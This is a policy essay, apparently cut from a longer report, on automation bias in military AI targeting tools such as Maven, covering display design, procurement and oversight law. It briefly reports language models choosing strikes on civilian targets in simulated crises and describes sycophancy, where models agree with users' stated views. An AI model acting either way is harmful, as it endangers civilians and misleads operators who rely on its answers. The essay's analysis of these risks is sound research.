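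Hiding the evidence behind a recommendation invites errors of commission, because it leaves the operator with no grounds for disagreeing. From 2013, an algorithm at the Dutch tax agency scored benefit applications for the risk of fraud, and an official decided whether to investigate. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes how managers deliberately gave these officials as little information as possible, showing them only whether an application was suspicious. The algorithm wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality, and officials frequently followed it.

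The best-tested remedy is to show the system's reasoning. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed which environmental factors the software had considered and how it expected them to affect each vehicle. With this information, students judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work easier.

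Earlier experiments from the same research group are a reason for some caution, because most of the gain came from accepting good advice rather than rejecting bad advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also reports that showing the reasoning usually helps, but that some studies found no benefit or a bias towards agreeing with the advice.

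This remedy also cannot reveal that a record is false, because reasoning that starts from a wrong label can still look sound. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of an algorithm that flips a coin. A user could understand it completely and still be unable to tell whether its answer was right.

Leaving out a record's age and source can also lead to errors of commission, because a ten-year-old label looks the same as yesterday's. The "F-14" label on the Vincennes's large screens had this fault. The obvious remedy is to show the date and source next to the label, and to write "date unknown" where there is no date. None of the experiments described here tested whether operators who see an old date check more carefully. The date should at least be on the screen, not behind a link. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that clickable sources influence people's trust in AI answers,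 so a link might reassure an officer who never opens it.

### Confidence scores and alerts

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles and gave the warning its highest level of certainty. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the system.

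High confidence scores encourage errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and low scores encourage people to reject good advice. Tatasciore and colleagues told about half of their students whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident each time it gave advice. The labels had no overall benefit. When the software was less confident, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and they took longer. In an older experiment on ice forming on aircraft, pilots who saw a continually updated confidence display were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. But many said they rejected all low-confidence advice.

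It also matters what the score refers to. A score of 92% beside a truck in the warehouse yard, like the yellow box around the truck, applies to the truck and not the building. Stating this on the screen would take very little work, although the effect is untested.

The main design choice for alerts is how much evidence the software needs before it raises one. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes errors of omission more likely, where operators miss something because the software didn't flag it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. In one of these studies, people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than spotting a false alarm.

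One proposed remedy is a graded alert, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", instead of a yes or no. Tatasciore and colleagues cite some experiments in which graded alarms worked better and others in which ratings, odds or percentages did not improve people's use of an aid.

### Rankings, defaults and alternatives

In a 1992 flight simulation described by Jovchevski and colleagues, three-quarters of pilots using an automated checklist followed its incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

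A ranked list with the first choice already selected has a similar effect. It makes operators more likely to accept a wrong item at the top (an error of commission) and overlook one further down that they should have acted on (an error of omission). According to a review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, bias tends to increase when software recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis.

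One remedy is to hide the recommendation until the operator has recorded a view. Romeo and Conti describe a study of radiologists and cardiologists that compared showing the AI's answer before and after doctors made their own judgement. Doctors who saw the answer first were more accurate overall, but wrong answers influenced them more. Those who judged first sometimes stuck to their own mistakes. The evidence that order matters is reasonably good, but it does not favour one order for every task. Asking for the operator's view first makes most sense when accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one.

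Combining several judgements into one score can also make people check less. In an experiment with 93 people choosing job candidates, those who saw a single matching score examined the details less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. But their decisions were no worse, so the case for separate scores is still weak.

Software can also present several courses of action, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher in military human-machine teaming, recommended this at a 2023 expert panel summarised in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). The recommendation is expert opinion rather than a test result. Presenting alternatives would achieve little if they were three different aircraft for bombing the same warehouse, so at least one option should be to wait for a new image.

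### Approval steps and logs

When an interface makes rejecting a recommendation more work than approving it, operators are more likely to approve wrong recommendations, which are errors of commission. Designers can remedy this by making both choices equally easy, or by asking for a short reason either way. These claims rest more on an argument about incentives than on experiments.

Without a log of past errors, an organisation can keep repeating them. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest recording which features lay behind wrong outputs, so that the system can warn users when the same combination recurs. Logging what operators do could also make them more careful, but the evidence is mixed. In one flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, having to justify their decisions led people to make fewer errors of both kinds, but only if they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance.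 In the job-candidate experiment, stressing responsibility had no significant effect on checking, but telling people about the system's possible errors made them check more.

How a headquarters uses its log may therefore matter more than whether it has one. If the weekly report includes only targets processed per hour, staff will feel accountable for speed.

### When do explanations increase misplaced trust?

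Explanations help most when checking them takes less effort than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. For example, following a line drawn through a hard maze is quicker than solving the maze. Two dated photographs of the warehouse, side by side, would be similarly easy to check, unlike a paragraph on why the software accepts the label.

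Many explanations fail this test. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not improve their decisions. They describe several ways in which explanations can make matters worse:

- People may treat the mere presence of an explanation as evidence that the system is trustworthy.
- Complex explanations take up attention that people need for checking.
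- Very simple ones can mislead too. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, explanations with little information were the most harmful when the AI was wrong.

The risk seems greatest among less experienced staff who know little about AI.

The heatmaps some radiologists use, which colour the parts of a scan that influenced the AI, closely resemble Maven's yellow boxes. In a study of 92 radiologists reading mammograms, heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, heatmaps tended to increase over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

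First impressions of a system can persist despite explanations. People who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Explanations made them more confident without correcting either tendency. This is a reason not to base operators' training on a sales demonstration, which naturally starts with the product's strengths.

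A few studies in the review found no automation bias. In these, including one with 124 police officers, people mainly followed advice that fitted what they already believed. If targeting staff behave the same way, they will find an explanation convincing because it supports the answer they expect, rather than because it is sound. Only five of the review's 35 studies concerned national security, so it is hard to know whether they do.

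### Cummings's moral buffer

An interface may also affect operators' sense of responsibility. In her 2006 paper, Cummings argued that an interface can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between people and the consequences of their actions.

Part of this distance is physical, because a person can launch a missile from over 1,000 miles away. Cummings draws on Stanley Milgram's experiments from the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks (which were fake). By her account, 70% of volunteers refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% when the victim was somewhere else. A screen can have a similar effect when it shows a building full of people as a symbol.

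One of her examples is a military mission-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thought such a character could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning, and warned designers against making weapons software resemble a video game.

The other part of the buffer comes from treating the computer as a decision-maker. Airline pilots ask "What is it doing?" about their automation, and participants in a study of 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. Cummings feared that people would come to see a system as a legitimate authority. Her example was APACHE, a hospital tool that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended doctors only to consult it. But because it had been consistently accurate, overworked staff might start to follow it by habit and feel that the computer, not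 they, had decided to end life support.

The argument about authority has some experimental support. In a 1998 experiment, 84 students rated the same reasoning as more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system than from a person. The argument about distance is harder to apply to interfaces. Milgram's volunteers obeyed a person, and Cummings did not test whether planners behaved differently without the dog. Screens can also make operators feel closer to the consequences, as when a drone crew watches the same house for days.

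Cummings also suggested involving as few people as possible in each decision, because responsibility weakens in a group. That could conflict with the need for independent checks. A better way to preserve responsibility might be to name one person who decides and to show that person the expected civilian deaths on the same screen as the approve button.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

Some designers deliberately make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two recent proposals for such friction.

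A *reflection machine* prompts the operator with questions, such as why the software chose the warehouse, what else could explain the lorries, or what information is missing. The operator has to respond before acting. Jovchevski and colleagues think people are less likely to over-rely on the machine because it provides questions instead of answers.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt the system's recommendation. An *undercutting* defeater shows that the system may be unreliable in this case, while a *rebutting* defeater offers independent evidence that its answer is wrong. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of software that labels a video clip "cat". Finding that the software relied mainly on the grass in the clip would undercut the label. Barking picked up by a separate detector would rebut it.

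In the warehouse example, the age of the record is an undercutting defeater, and a recent photograph of food deliveries is a rebutting defeater. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for automation bias because they give the operator counterevidence to weigh. But they require a second source, which may not exist. Undercutting defeaters are easier to produce, but they raise a doubt without resolving it, so they need to come with a practical next step, such as sending the target back for vetting.

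Operators also need easy access to information that could show they are wrong. The Vincennes had a log of commercial flights that could have identified the airliner, but the room was dark, the ship's sharp turns sent papers flying, and the operator had to account for four time zones.

The evidence for both proposals is mostly indirect. The closest tests involve *cognitive forcing*, which makes users think before they accept an answer, for example by delaying the AI's advice or asking for their own judgement first. In an experiment with 199 people choosing substitute ingredients for meals, cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thought. For defeaters,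 Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite evidence that people make better decisions when warned that a case is unlike the system's training data.

Reflection machines could also become another form to fill in. An operator who has to answer the same question 200 times will soon type "checked" without thinking. Jovchevski and colleagues propose varied questions based on what the operator wrote, possibly generated by a language model. They acknowledge that the user and the model might adapt to each other until the questions take little effort to answer.

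### What is different about language models?

A language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that confident but inaccurate answers encourage misplaced trust. Asking the model to explain its answers may not help. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, possibly by raising people's trust in the model.

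Language models also tend to agree with users' stated opinions, which is called *sycophancy*. An officer who writes "Confirm that this site still stores missiles" may get agreement and then count it as a second opinion. The interface could instead send the model a neutral question, such as "What is this building used for now?", and ask for evidence both for and against missile storage.

Summaries can hide uncertainty from operators. If an intelligence report describes the warehouse as "probably missile storage, based on one source, not confirmed since", a model might shorten this to "missile storage site". An officer who sees only the summary cannot know that the report gave reasons for doubt. The safest remedy is to copy the date, the number of sources and the original level of certainty into fixed fields that the model cannot rewrite.

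The experiments above did not test the remedies for sycophancy and for lost caveats, though these are sensible precautions. Showing the assumptions behind an answer is better supported. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which dividing a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped people verify and correct the AI's work. A target summary could similarly list "the building's use has not changed since the last inspection" as an assumption for the analyst to accept or reject.

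The provider's choice of model also affects what operators see. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises run with three language models. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini-2.5. These models are now old and acted without human operators, so the figures do not predict the behaviour of any current military product. But they suggest that replacing the model could change the options an officer sees, even if the interface stays the same.

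### Redesigning a target display

Suppose an analyst last checked the warehouse's record ten years ago, and the building has held food for the past six years. In the original display, the label, the box around the truck and the score of 92% seem to support one another, so the officer sees no reason to stop.

| Field | Before | After | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Missile storage" | "Recorded as missile storage", with the source | Provider can change the wording; the source needs military data |
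| Last inspection | Hidden | "Use last checked 10 years ago", as large as the label | Needs military data |
| Missing date | Blank | "No inspection on record" | Provider alone |
| Images | One, undated | The image used for the label beside the newest one, both dated | Needs military data |
| Confidence | "92%" | "92% match between this truck and a launcher; building not assessed" | Provider alone, if it built the vision model |
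| Reasons against | None | "Food company listed at this address" | Provider can search public sources; intelligence needs military data |
| Options | Three aircraft | Strike, request a new image, return for vetting, or remove | Provider can build the buttons; the military must staff the checks |
| Decision | "Approve" already selected | Nothing selected; a short reason for either choice | Provider alone |
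| Log | Name and time | Also the records opened and the warnings dismissed | Provider alone |

Showing the inspection date is the most important change, and the easiest to get wrong. Databases often store the date somebody last edited a record. If a clerk corrected the warehouse's coordinates last month, displaying that date would make a ten-year-old inspection look recent. The field has to show when somebody last checked what the building was for. The military may never have recorded that date, but a provider can still show that it is missing, even if the provider has no control over the data.

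The redesign could also fail if the search for reasons against the strike finds nothing and the officer takes the empty field as clearance. Some staff reportedly made a similar assumption before the Minab strike, expecting Maven to flag outdated information. The interface should therefore follow "No conflict found" with a list of the sources searched and their dates.

### What does friction cost?

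Every extra check takes time, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective interventions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A provider that judges its interface by user satisfaction could therefore remove the features that prevent errors.

Too many warnings can also make people miss more errors. In an invented example, a headquarters has 1,000 target records, of which 20 are wrong. If the software warns about every record older than one year, it produces 600 warnings and covers 19 of the 20 errors. If it warns only about records older than five years, it produces 150 warnings and covers 15 errors.

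The second setting can catch more errors, even though the first looks safer. Suppose operators, tired of false alarms, investigate only a fifth of the 600 warnings under the first setting, chosen more or less at random. They will do 120 checks and find about four errors. If they investigate three-fifths of the 150 warnings under the second, they will do 90 checks and find nine. At five minutes each, investigating every warning would take 50 hours under the first setting and 12.5 under the second.

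Each armed force would have to measure how quickly real operators start to ignore warnings. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that the best threshold also depends on the stakes, since a missile strike requires more certainty than rejecting a job applicant.

Friction suits some targets much better than others. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines are of limited use when people have only seconds to decide, as a Patriot crew might. The strongest checks belong on fixed targets with old records, such as the warehouse. The headquarters can then use the log to see whether the checks are working. If officers dismiss nearly every warning within two seconds, the checks are causing delay and annoyance without providing protection, and somebody needs to change the threshold, the warning or the workload.

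## Who decides how the product works, the military or the company?

The officer reviewing the warehouse strike cannot add an inspection date to the screen. The Pentagon could have required one in the contract, and the company could have included one without being asked. How much say each had depends largely on how the armed forces bought the software.

### Made to order or bought ready-made

When the military orders a custom weapon, it writes a specification, a contractor builds the weapon, and the military tests it against the specification. The contractor still makes many design choices. But if the specification doesn't mention the age of a record, the contractor has no contractual reason to display it, and adding the field later means negotiating and paying for a change.

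A commercial software company designs the product first, usually for many customers, then sells licences and keeps updating it. The buyer chooses among existing settings. The company might add the date field in its next update at no extra charge. It might also move the field behind a menu because other customers found the screen cluttered.

Maven lies somewhere between the two. The Pentagon has bought Maven licences under an exemption for commercial products, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Palantir sells similar software to businesses that manage supply chains, but few of them need it to handle classified information. A misleading screen could therefore come from the standard product, a feature made for the Pentagon, or a tool that military staff built on top of the software.

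Neither buying to a specification nor buying a continually updated product guarantees a good display. The Vincennes had screens built to a specification, and Ding's argument about late feedback from users applies mainly to that method. Continual updates let a company fix a bad screen within days, but also let it change a good one before anyone has checked how operators read the new version.

### Who controls each stage?

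The table shows the usual position for commercial software. A contract can change most of it.

| Stage | The military controls | The provider controls | What each may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The task, and how much error is acceptable | Which existing product to offer | Military: what the product does badly. Provider: how rushed its users will be |
| Contract | Which terms to insist on | Its standard terms, and the price of changing them | Military: what it will later need to inspect. Provider: future classified uses |
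| Design | Data feeds, access rights, its own workflows | Layout, defaults, alerts, ranking method | Military: which designs the company rejected, and why. Provider: which records are out of date |
| Testing | Field trials and the pass mark | Laboratory tests, and often which results to share | Military: the training data and known faults. Provider: performance on secret data |
| Fielding | Which units use it, for what, and how fast | Installation and technical support | Military: whether a new use goes beyond what the company tested. Provider: what that use is |
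| Training | Courses, and the time for them | Manuals and demonstrations | Military: faults missing from the manual. Provider: what staff actually learned |
| Update | Whether to accept or retest it, if the contract allows | What changes, and when | Military: side effects of the change. Provider: habits that depend on the old version |
| Incident | The investigation and the operational records | Version history and technical logs | Military: why the software gave that output. Provider: what happened on the ground |

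Some faults are visible only to someone with information from both the company and the military. Suppose the company knows that its confidence score covers the truck and not the building, and the military knows that half its warehouse records are more than five years old. Each fact seems manageable on its own, but together they mean that the screen will regularly show a high score next to a label nobody has checked for years.

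### What does fast contracting leave out?

In November 2025, the Pentagon began a purchasing overhaul that included a "mandate to accept more risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to buy software by one of two quick routes unless they had a reason not to. One, a Commercial Solutions Opening, treats everything the military buys through it as commercial. The other is an Other Transaction agreement, which Congress created for unusual suppliers such as universities and exempted from many ordinary contracting rules. According to government figures cited by Toh and Ayoub, spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

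There is a good case for faster procurement, because paperwork deters new companies and waiting three more years with an old, confusing system doesn't make an operator safer. Much of Toh and Ayoub's criticism concerns overcharging, which has little to do with whether an analyst misreads a map. Their point about information matters more here, because Other Transaction agreements give companies more freedom to keep the rights to technology the government paid them to develop, and a company that keeps those rights can limit what military testers see.

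A buyer in a hurry also has less room to bargain. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that when AI features are added as an upgrade to software an agency already licenses, the old agreement covers them. Changing the terms for AI means renegotiating the whole agreement, so the company's standard terms usually apply. An agency that orders from the government's central purchasing schedule gets whatever terms the central buyer accepted. A fully negotiated contract gives an agency the most room to demand transparency, such as advance notice of changes to the model, but negotiating one is slow and expensive.

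Dependence on a few suppliers makes bargaining even harder for the military. In 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. A threat to leave becomes less believable once so much work runs on one platform, although one large negotiation could have given the Army more leverage than 75 small ones. Some of Palantir's apparent competitors in military AI, including the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI, also use its technology.

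Officials have noticed the problem. Hegseth said in November 2025 that contractors should have at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme. Congress has told the intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms on data rights and on connecting different companies' software. But Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions* points out that agencies don't have to use the terms.

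To use a right to inspect, the military also needs people who can do the inspecting. In 2021, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, began asking companies to complete worksheets on how they tested their AI and protected it from manipulation. The unit's own review a year later found that contractors tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit removed its guidelines from its website in 2025.

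The Army had a similar problem with a battlefield communications system developed by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. An Army memo from September 2025 called the system a "black box" because the Army had no control over what users could see or do. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately. The memo was about security, not over-reliance, but an organisation that cannot set its users' permissions probably cannot change a default button either.

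### Who tests the operator and the software together?

The Pentagon's human-factors standard, MIL-STD-1472, has long set detailed criteria for displays, labels, alarms and controls. A military standard generally binds a company only if the contract cites it, which is less likely when the military buys a finished commercial product. The standard also sets no limit on how many wrong recommendations operators may approve, and a screen could meet every rule on letter size and colour and still omit the date.

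Operational testing should cover what the standard leaves out. American law defines this testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment works for typical military users. For Maven, that would mean a realistic exercise with planted errors.

The Army's augmented-reality headset shows what can happen when a buyer does not define what it will accept. In 2021 Microsoft won a contract worth up to $22 billion to develop the headset, which overlays information on what a soldier sees. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using it in battle. The next year, a congressman revealed that most of the soldiers who tried it had reported at least one physical impairment. By then the programme had cost about $1.5 billion. Microsoft had designed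 a headset that made people unwell, but the Army was responsible for deciding what was acceptable before it spent the money.

Published figures on Maven have a similar gap. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that its vision software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers. These results come from early testing and are weak evidence about the current models. They also compare the software with people, when the Pentagon needed to know how accurate soldiers were while using it. Soldiers who knew about the snow results might have ignored the software's advice in snow and been no less accurate, while those who had heard only the good-weather figure might have done worse with the software than without it.

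Hegseth has halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, which oversees 268 weapons systems, and ended its contractor support. Some industry leaders want the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify their own testing. Scale AI, which supplies the military with language models, has also developed a framework for testing such models. Toh and Ayoub compare this with American regulators' reliance on Boeing to certify its own aircraft before two fatal crashes. Companies have to be involved in testing because they know the software best. But their engineers cannot reproduce the conditions of a wartime headquarters, and they have a reason to prefer tests that their product will pass.

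### What happens after delivery?

Training is mostly the military's job. Rebecca Morgan, who directs a Pentagon security academy, said in December 2026 that the department was creating some "very basic" but required AI training (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*). General lessons may help people who have never used such tools, but an analyst could not learn from them that, for example, last week's update had made the vision model worse at telling food lorries from launchers. Only the provider or a tester could discover that.

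Frequent updates make a product hard to test. Suppose a proper trial with operators takes six weeks and the company releases a new version every two. By the time the results arrive, they apply to a product three versions old. Testers can't repeat the full trial for every update, but releasing updates untested lets errors in. A sensible compromise would be to run a short trial for any update that changes the model, an alert, a default or the wording of a recommendation. An update that only makes the map load faster could go straight to users.

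Official deadlines show the same mismatch. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing AI models. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) gives the deadlines as June 2027 for the framework and January 2028 for assessing the major systems, those with at least 500 users a year. Maven has far more users than that, and it has already changed its language model at least once. The framework must cover performance, security, documentation and testing procedures, but Congress did not expressly require it to cover how well people work with the model.

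Meanwhile, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave officials 120 days, until early October, to update purchasing procedures for the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 includes the phrase "speed wins". It isn't clear how the fast review and the slow framework fit together. If they don't, the Pentagon could change models several times before it agrees on how to assess them.

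After an incident, the military has the operational records and the company has the technical ones. Bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to collect reports of AI failures. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares the proposals, finds that most focus on technical failures and few specifically require reports on over-reliance or other failures in human-machine interaction. Reporting that focuses on technical failures could miss the kind of error that officials described after Minab. If staff took the absence of a warning as clearance, the software may have worked as designed, leaving no malfunction to report.

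### Why Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover Maven

The Pentagon's main policy on human judgement and AI weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Both types must have an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

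An analyst who picks a building from Maven's list and passes it to a pilot is using neither type of weapon. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves a serious gap, because the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The rule about understandable interfaces therefore applies to a missile's controls but not to the separate software that recommended the target. In their view, policymakers have neglected such software because they presume it preserves human judgement, although it narrows the options before anyone sees them.

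Other policies have partly covered the gap. According to Toh and Ayoub, a memorandum that President Biden issued in 2024 seemed to apply to AI that identifies targets. It required testing, impact assessments and operator training for high-impact uses, but an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements for a year and renew the waiver indefinitely. In March 2026 the Trump administration was still considering how to update the memorandum.

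Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. The Pentagon would then have to name one accountable person for each engagement, keep readable logs, conduct legal reviews, and have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. These duties would be useful, but "carefully" would need a definition, because a headquarters could otherwise comply by having a hundred people reread the same outdated record.

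A weapon covered by the directive also won't necessarily be reviewed. The Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever been required to go through the directive's senior review, and in 2023 it would not say whether that had changed. Officials can waive the review for "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Since the 2026 act, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive.

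Congress spent much of 2026 on proposals to close the gap. A May provision in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to revise the directive to include systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The revision would add rules on testing, human involvement, auditing and quick revalidation. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the idea a "big change." Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, agreed that such systems need oversight but worried that officials would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

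Bender's worry is reasonable, because the House wording is so broad that it could cover an AI weather forecast that a planner uses to time an attack. The House version would deal with this by having the Pentagon sort systems into categories with different requirements. The Senate version would sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgement they need, and would train staff to question and override the systems' output.

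Congress had enacted neither approach by 8 December 2026, the date on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That text also includes sections on the testing office's deputy directors and on another way to test some programmes. Even if the final act extends the directive, the Pentagon will have to write the detailed rules, including one on whether an update to a language model counts as a new system.

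### What did witnesses tell Congress?

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice lists five witnesses: Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*).

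Their warning fits the experiments in which people followed wrong advice even though they could refuse it. The hearing would have been more useful if the people who build and run the systems had been there to challenge that warning, but no company or serving Pentagon official was on the list. The commission cannot write legislation, so its hearings influence policy only if other committees take up the subject.

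Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, want legislators to question Defense Department officials about how they use AI in targeting and what protects civilians. According to the earlier Just Security article, the bills leave open how much time, information and independence an operator needs before human involvement works as a safeguard. The article also raises the questions of whether anyone can exercise independent judgement over hundreds of recommendations on a tight schedule, and whether approving the final output without examining the data and assumptions behind it counts as control.

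Officials could answer the question about time from their own logs, but they may have to ask the provider about the data and assumptions. Congress could therefore ask both the officials and the provider for the results of any test that compared operators' errors with and without the software. Learning that there was no such test would also be informative.

### What can a provider stop after the sale?

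Two disputes show how far a company can restrict a military customer.

In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. In September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that an internal review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the review relied on Microsoft's business records and did not look at the customer's content. Unit 8200 had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere before Microsoft disabled the services. Microsoft kept other Israeli military contracts.

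Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two limits already in Anthropic's contract, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insists it should be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". After designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon agreed with eight other companies in May 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

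According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration that xAI's Grok contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. The Pentagon was therefore already using at least one alternative to Claude.

Microsoft and Anthropic could each withhold a service but could not decide what the customer did next. Microsoft acted only after journalists told it what to look for. Anthropic had set its limits in advance, but Claude ran inside another company's platform. According to a Lawfare analysis of such contracts, a vendor in that position depends on the technical controls it can maintain after deployment to enforce its limits, whatever the contract says.

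Both disputes were about permitted uses, not the quality of an interface. Rules on permitted uses determine what the customer may use the product for, while the interface affects how well people do a task that the rules allow. Even if Anthropic had won every point, Maven could still have shown the warehouse's label without its date, because the contract for Claude did not restrict strikes that a person approves and Anthropic did not design the map. Palantir could add the date without forbidding any use.

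### Should a company be able to refuse an elected government?

The democratic objection to use restrictions is serious. Voters can remove a government but not the executives of Microsoft or Anthropic, who may also know less about a threat than the government does. Commanders cannot rely on a tool in their plans if its supplier might switch it off after an unfavorable news story. If that happened during an operation, soldiers or civilians could die.

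Supporters of the companies can reply that declining to sell something is different from deciding what a state may do, because a government can buy from another supplier, build its own software, or change the law. The Pentagon also accepted Anthropic's two restrictions before it tried to remove them, so the company did not add new conditions in the middle of a war.

This reply is convincing when the military has another supplier ready, but much less so when replacing one takes months. The military and the company can address the practical danger by agreeing on limits, notice periods and a handover before the sale. The democratic problem is harder to solve by contract. Lawfare notes that contracts lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes, and bind only the companies that sign them. If voters want a limit on autonomous weapons or surveillance, Congress is the right body to impose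 it on every supplier and on the Pentagon.

The objection is weak against a company that improves its interface or discloses a fault. A provider that writes "we have not tested this model in snow" leaves the decision with the government and gives it better information.

It is harder to say what a provider should do when the customer asks for a worse design. Suppose a headquarters wants "approve" selected by default because the extra click slows its staff. The headquarters has the authority to set its own pace, and it may know about an urgent threat that justifies the risk. But the company may have data from other customers on how many more errors people make with that default. It could share the data, record its objection and offer a short trial of both versions. Otherwise, the commander will choose without knowing how many more errors to expect.

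## What can the law demand of a provider?

If a headquarters insists on a pre-selected "approve" button and people die as a result, American law will probably protect the company that supplied it, as long as the company disclosed the risks it knew about. A company that chose the default itself has much weaker protection.

The relevant American law is mostly *tort* law, which lets an injured person claim compensation for a civil wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, claimants in a negligence case must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their injury. These rules usually come from state law, and military suppliers often argue that federal law *pre-empts* (overrides) them. If that argument succeeds, claimants are often left with no one to sue, because the US government is immune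 from claims about combat in wartime.

### When the government chose the design

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the manufacturer, Sikorsky, had designed the escape hatch badly, because it opened outwards against the water pressure and other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

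The Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four, that federal law can protect a manufacturer in this position. Under its *government contractor defence*, a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
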